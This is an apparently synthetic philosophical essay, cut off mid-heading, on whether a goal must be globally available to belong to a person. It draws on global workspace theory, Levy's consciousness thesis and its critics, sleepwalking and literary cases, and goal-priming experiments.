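# Must a goal be globally available to be one's own? Evidence from automatic goals, habits and neurological dissociations

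## What are global availability and the ownership of a goal?

People pursue many of their goals without thinking about them. A driver who knows the road can listen to the radio all the way home and afterwards remember none of the turns. Osborn and Blackmore (2006), in *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, gathered accounts of such drives with a questionnaire and found that they happen mostly to experienced drivers on familiar routes, who may recall the music or a conversation but not the driving. Still, the driver went home, and it would be odd to say she didn't want to. Was getting home her goal while she wasn't thinking about it?

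Some philosophers and scientists hold that a goal belongs to a person only if it is globally available, meaning that the person can use it in reasoning, speaking and controlling action. The philosopher Neil Levy has defended a view of this kind. The driver seems to be an exception, but whether she is depends on which senses of "available" and "belong" are meant, since both words have several.

A goal is a represented outcome that guides behaviour, so that the behaviour changes as needed to reach it. A knee-jerk reflex has a trigger but no goal. Philosophers class having a goal with desires and purposes as "pro attitudes", but they disagree about whether these are all fundamentally one mental state or many, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Desires at least have typical effects on what people do, feel and think. For example, someone who wants tea will usually make some,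 and will feel the urge for it if she doesn't. Such a pattern is much stronger evidence of a goal than a single movement after a single cue.

### Access consciousness and the global workspace

Discussions of availability usually start from the philosopher Ned Block's definition of access consciousness. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) called a state access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. These three conditions are together sufficient, but Block did not require the one about speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. He gave it the least weight of the three, though he granted that what people can report is often the best practical guide. Whether a state is access-conscious depends on what the rest of the system can do with its content,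 so it cannot be determined by examining one module of the mind alone. Block's standard examples are thoughts, beliefs and desires, so goals fall well within the definition.

The word "rational" excludes cases like blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of the visual field, yet they can reliably tell a vertical line from a horizontal one when an experimenter makes them guess. The information affects the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it or act on it unprompted. Block repeats a remark by the psychologist Anthony Marcel that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field, and adds that the example takes some poetic licence, since such patients probably could not make out a glass. Once the patient has guessed aloud, he can reason from what he heard himself say, but Block treats that as a separate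 state. Similarly, a woman may work out her goal from her own behaviour, much as an observer might, but it does not follow that the goal was available to her before.

Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state. Philosophers have long disputed whether either can occur without the other, but one can ask who owns a goal without settling that dispute.

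Block's definition doesn't explain how a brain could make a content so widely available. Global workspace theory is an attempt to explain this. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in *A cognitive theory of consciousness* (1988), and the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache set out a version in terms of neurons in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001). The theory begins with a large number of specialised processors that work in parallel, each on a narrow job such as recognising faces or keeping the body upright. None of this work requires consciousness. In one experiment that Dehaene and Naccache review, people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five, just after the experimenters had flashed another number that was masked so that people couldn't see it. The hidden number sped up the answer, and the closer it was to the visible number, the greater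 the effect. It also produced measurable activity in the motor cortex before the main response. Unconscious processing can be more complex than conscious processing. Recognising a face is a complex computation that can run without attention, whereas subtracting 8 from 21 is trivial but takes conscious effort.

The outputs of these processors compete for a shared store, the workspace. The competition depends on each signal's own strength and on attention, which amplifies some signals over others. If the activity passes a threshold, long-range connections between brain areas sustain it and it spreads, which the theory's proponents call ignition. Otherwise it dies out. The workspace has a very limited capacity, which Dehaene (2026), in the Collège de France lecture *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, puts at a single coalition of processors at any moment.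 One sign of this limit is the attentional blink, in which people attending to one brief image often fail to see a second one that closely follows it.

Broadcast is the last step. The workspace sends the winning content to the other processors, including those for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention, so systems that aren't directly connected can use the same information. Dehaene illustrates the difference with the low-fuel light in a car. The car's electronics switch the light on but do nothing else with the information. A driver who notices the light can look for a petrol station, change the route, mention it to a passenger or decide to risk it. Dehaene considers this kind of availability a form of information processing that machines could in principle have, so the question about goals arises for them too.

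These accounts come from the theory's own advocates, and rival theories of consciousness exist. But the notion of access does not depend on the details about neurons. Even if ignition turned out to be the wrong mechanism, information that affects one response would still differ from information that a person can put to almost any use.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggest something close to the claim about goals, namely that starting an intentional action spontaneously may require consciousness. Their evidence is that patients with blindsight never begin a visually guided action in the blind field unless someone prompts them. They describe this part of their paper as more speculative than the rest, and it concerns the information a person uses to begin an action, not the action's goal. In a footnote, they also accept that a complex task such as driving, which at first takes conscious effort,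 can with practice run without conscious control.

### Accessed and accessible

A mental content can be available without being in use. *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, 2006) builds a classification on this distinction. In subliminal processing, the signal is too weak to set off ignition, even when the person attends to it. In preconscious processing, the signal is strong enough but attention is elsewhere, and the content is held in a temporary store from which it could quickly reach the workspace. Processing becomes conscious when the content reaches the workspace. The paper also describes contents that cannot reach it for structural reasons, for instance because the neurons that carry them lack the right connections to the workspace.

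| Kind of content | Does the workspace broadcast it now? | Would attention bring it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | Yes | It is already in |
| Preconscious | No | Yes |
| Subliminal | No | No, the signal is too weak |
| Disconnected from the workspace | No | No, the connections are missing |

A content is accessed when the workspace is broadcasting it, and accessible when the workspace would broadcast it if the person attended to it or were asked about it. This classification comes from work on briefly presented images and has to be extended to fit goals. The preconscious store holds an image for a few hundred milliseconds, whereas a goal such as driving home may last half an hour. A plan for next summer may be stored for weeks only as a pattern of connection strengths between neurons, and Dehaene and colleagues count knowledge in that form as inaccessible until the brain uses it to recreate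 a pattern of firing. By the definition above, however, the plan is accessible, because the person will describe it when asked. Baars considers similar cases. He lists "your intentions regarding a friend" and the ability to drive a car among the things his reader is probably not conscious of at that moment, and he thinks the nervous system represents and actively processes them anyway.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether a theory of consciousness should require actual access to information or only accessibility. Chalmers (1997), in *Availability*, chose accessibility, which he called "direct availability for global control". He discussed Block's example of a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Chalmers's view, the information about the noise was directly available all along, but the person had not accessed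 it. Dennett (2001), in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, argued that a content must actually exert influence over time to be conscious, and that the potential to do so is not enough. He compared consciousness to fame, and imagined a first-time novelist who has a magazine cover, a television appearance and a book tour all arranged when an earthquake destroys San Francisco and takes up the world's attention for a month. The novelist has everything that normally suffices for fame but does not become famous.

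*Concepts of Consciousness*, a revised version of Block's article, replaced "poised" with "broadcast" because critics had pointed out that being poised is only a disposition, whereas experience is something that occurs. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar thinks Block should have kept "poised". His paper *In Praise of Poise* discusses a case from the philosopher Tyler Burge that gave the critics' objection much of its force. Someone pictures a rainy night in Salisbury while his mind is also working on a philosophical problem. He could bring the philosophical thoughts to consciousness at any moment but has not done so. Stoljar argues that switching to "broadcast" does not resolve the problem the case raises, and that a better definition would combine poise with attention. The case's implications for definitions of consciousness are still disputed, but it clearly illustrates content that is accessible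 and has not been accessed.

So "a goal must be globally available to be one's own" can express two different claims. The strong claim is that a goal is a person's own only while she is accessing it. Because the workspace holds so little, she would then own hardly more than one goal at a time. She would stop having the goal of finishing her degree whenever she turned to a crossword, and have it again when she put the crossword down. That is hard to believe, and the driver's case refutes it if getting home was her goal while she listened to the radio.

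The weak claim is that the goal must be accessible. The driver fits this claim, because if someone asked her at any point where she was going, she would say "home". The weak claim is therefore the one that deserves a serious test, and even good evidence that people were not thinking about a goal does not count against it. But "accessible" needs a limit. If it covered whatever a person might discover about herself after years of therapy, hardly anything could count against the claim. We can take the limit from Chalmers's word "direct", which he meant to exclude contents that a person can retrieve only with some work.

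### Four senses in which a goal can be one's own

The brainstem holds blood pressure within a certain range and corrects it when it drifts. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the workings of this system probably never reach the workspace, however hard a person tries to introspect. One might loosely say that the system has a goal, but few people would say that the person has the goal of keeping her blood pressure in that range. (She may acquire such a goal after a visit to the doctor, but that is a new mental state, which she can talk about and plan around.) The driver, by contrast, does want to get home. A person has attributive ownership of a goal if it is correct to ascribe the goal to the whole person and not only to a part of her mind or brain.

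A person can have a goal without endorsing it. To endorse a goal is to accept it on reflection, though philosophers disagree about exactly what that takes. A smoker who has sworn to quit but is walking to the shop for cigarettes has the goal of buying them without endorsing it.

Having a goal also does not settle whether a person is morally responsible for it, in the sense of deserving praise or blame. A three-year-old who schemes to get her brother's toy is pursuing a goal of her own, but most adults would hesitate to blame her the way they would blame another adult.

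The sense of agency is the experience of being the one who performs an action. It can be mistaken. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected button at a crossing may feel that she stopped the traffic, even though a timer controls the lights.

The claim about global availability concerns attributive ownership. This is easily confused with the other kinds of ownership, because people can say "that wasn't really me" to deny any of the four. A patient who says it about her own hand may be reporting that the movement felt alien, disapproving of it, or asking not to be blamed. Only further evidence can show whether the goal behind the movement was hers.

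Access, as workspace theory describes it, also does not by itself establish that a person owns anything. Shanahan (2005), in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, equates Block's access consciousness with broadcast to many brain processes. He warns in a footnote against confusing this access, a relation among parts of the brain, with a person's access to her own mind. Shanahan provisionally endorses the theory but does not think that a workspace by itself makes a subject. He argues that the processes must also serve to control one body, located in one place, and that the broadcast information must describe the world from that body's point of view. Even on this sympathetic view, then, showing that a goal is hers takes more argument than showing that many processes in her brain can use it.

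### What a counterexample needs

Put as a conditional, the weak claim is that if a goal is a person's own, then it is accessible to her. To refute it one has to find a goal that is hers and that she cannot access. For any proposed case this comes to three questions:

1. Is there really a goal, or only a trigger that sets off a movement?
2. Is the goal the person's own, in the attributive sense?
3. Is it unavailable to her, so that neither attention nor a direct question would bring it to mind?

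A case refutes the claim that a goal must be globally available to be one's own only if the person has a goal, the goal is their own, and it is not globally available. The driver has a goal of their own, but it is globally available. The control of blood pressure is not globally available, but it is not the person's own goal, and it may not involve a represented outcome either.

We need separate evidence for whether a goal is globally available and whether it is the person's own. If the only reason to deny that a goal belongs to someone is that she cannot report it, the claim that ownership requires global availability becomes true by definition, and the case cannot test it. We have to judge ownership by something else, such as how the goal fits with her other aims or changes with what she believes. People leave out many things they could have mentioned, so silence does not prove that a goal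 was inaccessible. A fluent account of a goal does not prove that the person had access to it either, because people also make things up. Dehaene and Naccache cite split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, and who give plausible but false explanations of what the right hemisphere has made them do.

A person can disown a goal that is globally available. Suppose a man feels a recurrent urge to go back and check the stove. He can describe the urge, argue against it and plan his mornings around it, but he insists that it is no part of him. If he is right in the attributive sense, availability is not sufficient to make a goal one's own, though it could still be necessary. If he means only that he wishes the urge would go away, he does not endorse the goal, but it may still be his.

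## Why might a goal have to be globally available to be the person's own?

If global availability matters to ownership, it must be because of what it makes possible, since a goal does not become a person's own just because many processes in her brain can use it. Neil Levy gave the fullest account of this in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), where he argued that broadcasting a mental content across the brain brings it into contact with the rest of what a person believes and values, and that a content without such contact does not express her.

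According to the philosopher Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Neil Levy’s Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015), Levy defends a "consciousness thesis" that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she is conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. These are the facts as she believes them to be, so a man who sneaks off with a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow may be blameworthy even if the widow is rich and had thrown the bag away.

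Levy offers this only as a necessary condition. (He argues separately that nobody is ever responsible for anything, because of luck.) The thesis also doesn't require people to start their movements by a conscious act of will. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found that brain activity leading up to a hand movement began about 350 milliseconds before people reported an urge to move. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, reply that responsible actions usually take much longer than that and often follow conscious deliberation. Levy is concerned with whether weighing up reasons can affect what a person does.

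### Levy's argument

The part of the argument that bears on ownership has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only when the workspace broadcasts a content can it interact with the full range of a person's beliefs, values and goals.
2. An action expresses the person only if the contents that drive it have interacted with that full range.
3. So if the workspace has not broadcast the contents that drive an action, the action does not express the person.

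The first premise comes from global workspace theory. The second is a claim about persons, and Levy supports it with cases. In one experiment, the psychologists Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to rate a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other was well educated, and the experimenters varied which was which. People preferred the man either way, and rated whichever quality he had as more important for the job. On Levy's reading, they were conscious only of the reason they had made up. They could compare that reason with their values and found no conflict, but they had no chance to do the same with their preference for a man, which some would have given up if they had. Levy accepts that the decision was sexist but denies that its sexism expressed the participants' own view of the world.

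In a parallel argument about control, Levy claims that people control only what they can assess as a reason for or against acting. His argument about expression is closer to attributive ownership. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, report his view that only widely broadcast representations properly belong to the person, rather than to some component of her mind, and that she is no more responsible for the workings of her visual system than for her digestion. Levy is more cautious in the abstract of a later lecture, *Leverhulme Lecture 2* (2016), where he says that "under many circumstances" the states behind implicit bias do not belong to the agent in a way that makes it right to identify her with them.

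### From facts to goals

Being unaware of a fact is different from being unaware of a goal. Suppose a nurse gives a patient an injection to relieve his pain, and someone has swapped the labels so that the syringe contains poison. She is unaware of the most important fact about her action but could tell anyone what she is trying to do. Levy's thesis may excuse her, but it does not imply that relieving the pain was not her goal. To get from his argument to a claim about goals, we have to add two more premises:

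4. What the argument says about contents in general is true of goals in particular.
5. If a goal cannot express the person in this way, it is not hers in the attributive sense.

Premise 4 assumes that a goal can enter the workspace, which some philosophers doubt. In *Moral Responsibility and Consciousness* (2012), King and Carruthers argued from evidence in cognitive science that no conscious mental states play the right causal role to be attitudes such as decisions. *Consciousness, Implicit Attitudes and Moral Responsibility* (Levy 2011) explains that this rests on Carruthers's view that people learn about their own attitudes by interpretation, not introspection. If so, and if a goal had to be conscious as an attitude to be a person's own, nobody would own any goals. Levy replied in *A role for consciousness after all* that the evidence need not worry philosophers. We can avoid the dispute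 by asking only whether the outcome is available. The driver in the last section can think "home" and plan a route there, whether or not she is ever directly conscious of wanting to go home.

Levy's argument requires only that a goal has been exposed to the rest of the person's mind. The smoker on her way to the shop meets this requirement, since she swore to quit and is going anyway. Her goal is her own even though it conflicts with her considered values, so premise 5 would be false if "express" meant "agree with".

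The argument also has to cover goals that the workspace could broadcast but isn't broadcasting now. Otherwise it supports only the strong claim, which the driver's case refutes. The natural way to cover them is to say that an accessible goal is open to correction. If the driver hears on the radio that a fire has closed her daughter's school early, she will remember where she was going and turn round. The reason for the weak claim is then that a goal is hers because the rest of what she believes and wants can change it.

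The claim that a goal must be globally available to be the person's own is different from a claim about what kind of being can have goals of its own. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent needs no subjective experience but, citing Levy, takes access consciousness to be "straightforwardly necessary" for moral agency. A person might meet that requirement, because she can access thousands of her thoughts, and still have one goal that she can't access.

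### The forgotten anniversary

Levy calls the availability he requires "personal availability". Information is personally available when the person can retrieve it easily and without effort, and when it is "online", meaning that it is guiding her behaviour. Retrieval is easy when a large range of ordinary cues would bring the information to mind, without a leading question. Levy doesn't define personal availability in terms of broadcasting, but he thinks that, empirically, personally available information and broadcast information are the same.

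Levy's example is a woman who has forgotten that today is her wedding anniversary and has arranged to go out with friends. While dressing, she picks a particular necklace because her husband gave it to her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date is online, because it affects her choice of necklace, but she cannot easily retrieve it. She has seen her husband several times that week, looked at the date when she made her plans and walked past the wedding photographs in the hall, and none of this reminded her. Levy concludes that the knowledge is not personally available, and that its effect on her choice does not make her responsible for forgetting.

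Easy retrieval isn't enough either. King and Carruthers point out that the woman might be travelling in a remote place, out of contact with her husband. Any of the usual cues would have reminded her, but there weren't any, so we would be readier to excuse her.

Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, objects to the requirement that the information be online. In his version of the stolen bag case, the thief believes that the bag belongs to a poor woman, and this thought makes it harder for him to take it. He steals it because of an unconscious wish to impress his dead father. The thought of the woman's poverty does not motivate the theft, so it isn't online in the sense Hatcher takes Levy to mean. Yet the thief seems blameworthy because he had that thought and took the bag anyway.

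Requiring a goal to be active now would exclude some goals that are a person's own. A woman's plan to walk in the Alps next summer may have no effect on what she does today, but it is still her plan. If we adapt Levy's idea to ownership, we should drop this requirement but still require that the goal be easy to retrieve. A counterexample should nevertheless involve an active goal, because we need evidence that the goal exists.

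Easy retrieval is also a stricter requirement than accessibility as defined in the last section, which required only that a direct question would bring the content to mind. If the woman's friend asked her what day it was, she might suddenly remember the anniversary. Her knowledge of it would then be accessible, even though a week of cues had failed to bring it up. The same could happen with a goal. Suppose she chose the necklace to mark the day. If she would say so when asked why she was wearing it, her goal fits the weak claim, although it might fail Levy's test. If she sincerely said that it went with her dress, and no direct question would bring the goal to mind, it would be a candidate counterexample. But we would then need some reason to think that she had the goal of marking the day, and that the necklace had not simply come to feel right for the date.

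### Kenneth Parks and action scripts

Early on 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, got up, apparently still asleep, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home. He choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Then he drove to a police station and told the officers he thought he had killed people. He seemed to notice the severe cuts on his hands only after he got there. His defence was that he had been sleepwalking. He and several relatives had a history of it, two sleep studies found abnormalities, he was under great stress, and he had got on well with both victims. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992.

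Levy has to explain how anyone could do something so complicated without awareness. He mentions another patient, who had taken the sleeping drug zolpidem. She got out of bed, logged on to her email and in six minutes sent three messages inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day, but afterwards she remembered nothing.

His explanation is that such people follow action scripts, which are chains of stored movements that run to their end once a suitable stimulus sets them off. Someone learning to drive a manual car has to think about the clutch, the lever and the accelerator. With practice, each movement comes to trigger the next, and a smaller, more local set of brain areas can run the whole sequence. A person must be conscious to learn a script but may not need to be conscious to run it. While running it, she can respond to the world, as Parks responded to the bends in the road, but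 only in ways that past learning has built into the script. Other information has no effect, even if she would see at once that it mattered if she were aware of it.

The theory therefore predicts that behaviour without awareness will be inflexible. According to Levy, Parks was not aware that he was stabbing an innocent person, or that she was begging him to stop. Her pleas could not trigger the concerns that would have made him stop, so the attack didn't express who he was.

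If the script account is correct, however, Parks is a poor test of whether a goal must be available to be one's own. A chain in which each movement triggers the next needs no represented outcome, so by the definition used here it might involve no goal that could belong to anyone. The account also fits some parts of these episodes better than others. Parks had presumably driven to that house many times but never practised the attack. The emailer had a routine for typing and sending, but that routine alone does not explain why she was inviting people to dinner the next day. A goal may have been guiding her, but we would still need to know whether she would have named it if someone had asked what she was doing.

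Researchers can test the prediction on people who are awake. If someone pursued a goal without knowing it and adjusted to new obstacles in ways she had never practised, that would count against Levy's first premise. Experiments on unconsciously triggered goals have looked for this kind of flexibility.

### What else sleep shuts down

King and Carruthers accept the workspace theory of access consciousness and agree that Parks was not responsible, but they think Levy is wrong about why. Sleepwalking happens in the deepest stages of non-REM sleep. Recordings show activity in pathways between the thalamus and the motor regions of the cingulate cortex, while most of the rest of the cortex, including the prefrontal areas for decision-making, stays inactive. The amygdala may still respond to simple threats, but the rest of the brain's network for evaluation is also shut down. Parks therefore lacked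 both awareness and the use of his values. Either could explain why the attack did not express who he was, and the case does not show which one does.

This objection is strong because it applies to any case in which unawareness comes with a general loss of function. To isolate the effect of unawareness, we need someone whose values work normally while one mental content stays out of the workspace. King and Carruthers think everyone is in this situation all the time.

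Their argument begins with how contents get into the workspace. Attention largely determines this, and a person's current goals direct her attention. A second network competes for it. Researchers usually call it the saliency network, but King and Carruthers prefer "relevance network", because it not only reacts to loud noises and sudden movements but also compares stimuli and memories outside attention with the person's standing values and goals. For example, a guest absorbed in one conversation at a party may suddenly hear someone behind her say her name. Some part of her mind must have been processing the other conversation and picked out her name as important. Researchers who model such shifts of attention describe them as functionally equivalent to weighing costs against benefits.

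On this view, when the woman saw the date, her knowledge that it was her anniversary may have become active and then lost the competition because it mattered less to her at that moment than arranging the evening. Her husband might well complain that she would have remembered if she had cared enough, and King and Carruthers think such a complaint can be reasonable. They would judge her more leniently if she had been distracted by serious trouble at work than by her fantasy football team.

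They note that losing one competition for attention does not show that she cares little about her marriage. They also discuss parents who forget a child in a hot car. If the parent's knowledge that the child was still there became active but failed to draw attention away from a meeting, they think the forgetting may show a lack of proper concern in those circumstances, however much the parent loves the child. If the thought of danger never became active, the forgetting does not show a lack of concern. They admit that in most real cases we don't have enough evidence to know which thoughts were active, so although the account describes something that could happen, we can rarely confirm that it did.

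Levy could also reply that a filter can be sensitive to what a person cares about without its selections being her decisions, just as a secretary may know which calls her boss would want and still be the one who decides which to put through. King and Carruthers answer that unconscious decisions to shift attention are the same type of event as decisions reached by conscious reasoning, and take place in the same brain networks. If that is right, it is hard to count one kind as the person's own and the other as the work of a mechanism inside her. Their answer therefore depends on the claim that the two are the same type of event, which goes well beyond the fact that people notice their names at parties.

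If King and Carruthers are right about all of this, Levy's first premise is false as it stands, because a content can meet at least some of a person's values without being broadcast. But the weak claim about goals could still be true, because the people in their examples could easily state the relevant goals and values. The party guest knows that she cares what people say about her, and the woman with the necklace would say that her marriage matters to her. Both concerns were accessible, even though neither woman was accessing hers at the time.

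King and Carruthers also grant that conscious reflection draws on more of a person's beliefs and values than a snap decision does. An interviewer who rejects a Black candidate because he "doesn't feel right" may be acting on a simple dislike, and a minute's thought might have brought in the interviewer's belief in equality. This suggests that a thought's access to the rest of the mind comes in degrees. Even conscious deliberation does not compare a thought with everything a person believes. If goals also express a person to different degrees, Levy's argument may show that an accessible goal is more fully a person's own without showing that an inaccessible one isn't hers at all.

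### Huckleberry Finn

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly attacks the second premise, that only what has interacted with the rest of a person's mind can express her. Her best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck is travelling with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, when they come across men hunting for runaways. Huck grew up in the slave-owning South and believes he ought to give Jim up, but he finds he can't, and he thinks he has done wrong. On Arpaly's reading, Huck is responding to something like Jim's humanity without recognising it as a reason, and he deserves praise for it.

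If she is right, an unrecognised motive can express someone better than his conscious principles do. Huck might have followed what he had been taught if he had compared all of it with his sympathy. King and Carruthers mention the more general idea that what people do without reflection sometimes reveals more about them than what they do carefully.

Shepherd and Levy reply that because Huck is unaware of the facts that make his action right, he can't assess its moral significance against his own values. They conclude that he has much less control, and that the action reveals much less about him, than Arpaly supposes. Hatcher defends a consciousness requirement differently. After protecting Jim, Huck reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had handed Jim over. Huck is therefore conscious of two conflicting feelings, although his upbringing has given him words for only one of them.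 Hatcher thinks Huck is conscious of what moves him in much the same way that people can see shades of colour they can't name.

Whichever reading is best, Huck knows what he is trying to do. He wants the men to go away without finding Jim, and he could say so to anyone he trusted, but he cannot explain why he wants this. The case may be a counterexample to Levy's claim about moral facts, but it is not yet one to the claim about goals. To make it one, we would have to show that a further goal, such as treating Jim as an equal, guided Huck and was not just a reader's description of what he did.

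### Levy's later answers

Shepherd and Levy also give a general reply to the examples. They think that our reactions to Huck, or to someone who forgets a friend's birthday, depend on everyday ideas about what consciousness does. If its role is to bring information together, as workspace theory suggests, those reactions may be unreliable. This reply helps only if premise 1 is true, and Hatcher describes two scientific objections to that premise. In a 2015 symposium on Levy's book, Chandra Sripada argued that people have enough separate "motivational modules" to respond flexibly to reasons without bringing all the information together. Liad Mudrik and colleagues argued in 2011 that unconscious processes can integrate information too. Shepherd and Levy acknowledge Sripada's dissent only briefly.

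Levy offers a more specific test of what belongs to a person in *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, a post about implicit bias on the philosophy blog Brains. People will pay extra for clothes that a celebrity they like has worn, but less if the clothes have since been washed. Association alone can't easily explain this, because people like clean laundry, so the process seems more like inference. But in other experiments, a label reading "not poison" bothered people, apparently because the "not" had no effect on the process behind their reaction. Levy concludes that implicit attitudes are "patchy endorsements", which enter into some inferences but not others, whereas beliefs combine fairly freely with whatever else a person thinks.

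We could judge ownership by how widely a state enters into the person's thinking, which seems to avoid relying on what people can report. But Block's definition of access also includes being usable in reasoning, so this test comes close to making the weak claim true by definition.

Caruso raised a different worry in the same symposium. In *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, he accepted Levy's thesis but concluded that it excuses a great deal. Levy had answered an earlier version of this worry in his book, using an experiment on students at a Princeton seminary. On their way to give a talk, the students passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Of those told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those who had plenty of time. Levy accepts that factors people are unaware of can greatly affect whether they do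 the right thing. But a student who walked past knew that he was walking past a man who seemed to need help. Similarly, a person may not know what gave her a goal and still know what the goal is.

### Which cases could test which premises

Experiments that trigger goals without people's knowledge bear most directly on premise 1, that a mental content must be broadcast to interact with the rest of the mind. If such a goal led to flexible behaviour and gave way when it conflicted with something the person cared about more, then a goal could interact with her values without being broadcast. The experimenters would have to show that people were unaware of the goal itself, not just of what triggered it.

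Habits and skills challenge premise 2 because many of them began as deliberate actions. A commuter may have chosen her route years ago, drawing fully on her beliefs and values, and now follow it without thinking. If following it still expresses who she is, past contact between the goal and her beliefs and values may be enough to make the goal her own. But we first need to find out whether a habit still has a goal or is only a learned sequence of actions.

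The neurological cases test premise 5, that if a goal is isolated, it is not the person's own. Patients with an anarchic hand are awake and often object to what the hand is doing, so at least some of their values are working, whereas Parks's were not. Utilization behaviour is a less clear test because it follows frontal damage that may also impair evaluation. In split-brain patients, a content may be widely available within one hemisphere but missing from the other. Premise 1 refers to the full range of a person's beliefs and values, and it is unclear whether these patients still have a single such range.

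## What did the experiments on unconsciously triggered goals find?

In goal priming, experimenters show people words or images meant to trigger a goal without their knowing it. The method grew out of research on how reading a word affects what people do next. In 1996 the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues asked 34 students at New York University to unscramble sentences such as "they her bother see usually" and then to fetch the experimenter, who was busy talking to someone. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that students who had unscrambled sentences about rudeness were more likely to interrupt than those whose sentences were polite or neutral.

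A student who interrupts after reading "bother" need not have the goal of being rude. The word may only have made interrupting come to mind more readily. To show that a goal was involved, researchers needed behaviour that an activated idea alone would not produce. Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues looked for such behaviour in the five experiments of *The automated will* (2001). It became the best-known work in the field, but other laboratories have since had trouble reproducing the field's results.

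### The five experiments of 2001

The first experiment used word-search puzzles. The first puzzle contained words such as "win" and "achieve" for some students, and neutral words for the comparison group. All the students then did more puzzles, which had nothing to do with achievement. Those who had seen the achievement words found 26 words on average, compared with 21.5 for the others.

The second experiment tested cooperation. Students unscrambled sentences with or without words like "helpful" and "share", then played a game in which they fished the same lake as another player. After each catch they decided how many fish to put back, and both players would lose if the stock fell too low. The experimenters also told half of the students to cooperate. Both the instruction and the hidden theme of the sentences led students to put back more fish.

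The third experiment tested whether the achievement words had only changed how students saw the puzzles, so that a game looked like a test. After the priming, some students did puzzles and others gave their impression of a person whose behaviour was ambiguous. When students began these tasks right away, the achievement words affected both the puzzle scores and the impressions. When they first spent five minutes drawing a family tree, the effect on impressions disappeared but the effect on puzzle scores grew.

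In the fourth experiment, students made words out of letter tiles, and a voice on an intercom told them when to stop. A hidden camera showed that 57% of the students primed with achievement words carried on after being told to stop, compared with 22% of the others. In the fifth, the experimenters interrupted a word task and later let students choose between going back to it and rating cartoons, which most people would enjoy more. Of the primed students, 66% went back to the word task, compared with 32% of the others.

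Afterwards, the experimenters asked the students whether they had noticed any connection between the tasks. The students did not think the first task had influenced them.

### The marks of a goal

The later experiments depend on a difference psychologists had long described between goals and other mental contents. An activated idea fades within minutes unless something renews it, whereas a goal normally stays active, or even gets stronger, until the person reaches it or gives it up. For example, reading the word "letter" makes someone quicker to recognise "envelope" only briefly, but someone who has to post a letter tends to keep it in mind until she has posted it.

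So a delay should weaken the effect of an activated idea but not the effect of a goal, unless something during the delay satisfies the goal. Weingarten and colleagues describe a study by Chartrand and colleagues in which primes for thrift or prestige affected shopping choices more after eight minutes than after three. Goals should also produce persistence and resumption, because a person who wants an outcome they haven't yet achieved has a reason to work past an obstacle and to return after an interruption.

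Some of these marks are more convincing than others. A student who keeps moving letter tiles after the signal might just be absorbed. Going back to a tedious task after a break, when there are cartoons to look at, is harder to explain without a goal. The growth over the delay is the hardest result to reconcile with the rival explanation, because the effect of the same words grew or faded over time depending on what the experimenters measured.

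The marks suggest that the primed students had some goal, but they don't show which one. A student who returned to the word task might have wanted to achieve something, to finish what she had started, or to please the experimenter.

### How a hidden word could lead to effort

In *The Unconscious Will*, the psychologists Custers and Aarts (2010) observed that most theories of goal pursuit include three steps: an outcome comes to mind, the person considers whether she can bring it about, and she assesses whether it is worth having. Most theories assume that the last two steps require consciousness, but Custers and Aarts argued that learned associations can do both jobs.

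The first association is between actions and their outcomes. People learn what their movements bring about, so that later the thought of an outcome is enough to prepare the movement. William James called this the ideomotor principle. When we think of picking up a cup, the arm moves, although we don't know which muscles it uses. A later chapter, *Does Goal Pursuit Require Conscious Awareness?* (Custers, Vermeent and Aarts, 2019), represents a pure habit as s → r, in which a stimulus directly triggers a response, and goal pursuit as s → o′ → r → o. In goal pursuit, the stimulus activates a representation of the outcome (o′), which brings about the response (r), which produces the actual outcome (o). The representation o′ makes this a goal in the sense used here.

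The second association is between the outcome and positive feeling. If someone has often been happy when making money, the idea of money comes with a reward signal. The idea alone is enough to prepare the action, but the reward signal produces the effort needed to keep going, get round obstacles or break from a routine, unless a more rewarding goal takes priority.

In a 2008 experiment by Aarts, Custers and Marien, young adults squeezed a handgrip when they saw a start sign. Beforehand, the experimenters flashed words about physical exertion too briefly for them to see, either with or without positive words such as "good". People exposed to the exertion words began squeezing sooner, but they squeezed harder and for longer only if those words had come with positive ones. How motivated they said they were did not depend on which words had been flashed.

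An earlier study tested whether people would pursue a familiar goal in an unfamiliar way. Custers and Aarts told teenagers and young adults that they could enter a lottery for tickets to a popular student party if there was time after a test of their computer mouse skills. Those who had been shown hidden words about socialising worked faster on the test. The effect was larger in people who had stronger positive associations with socialising, as measured by a separate task. Moving a mouse quickly is not a practised way of getting to a party, so a stored sequence of movements is unlikely to explain the result.

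### Squeezing for coins no one could see

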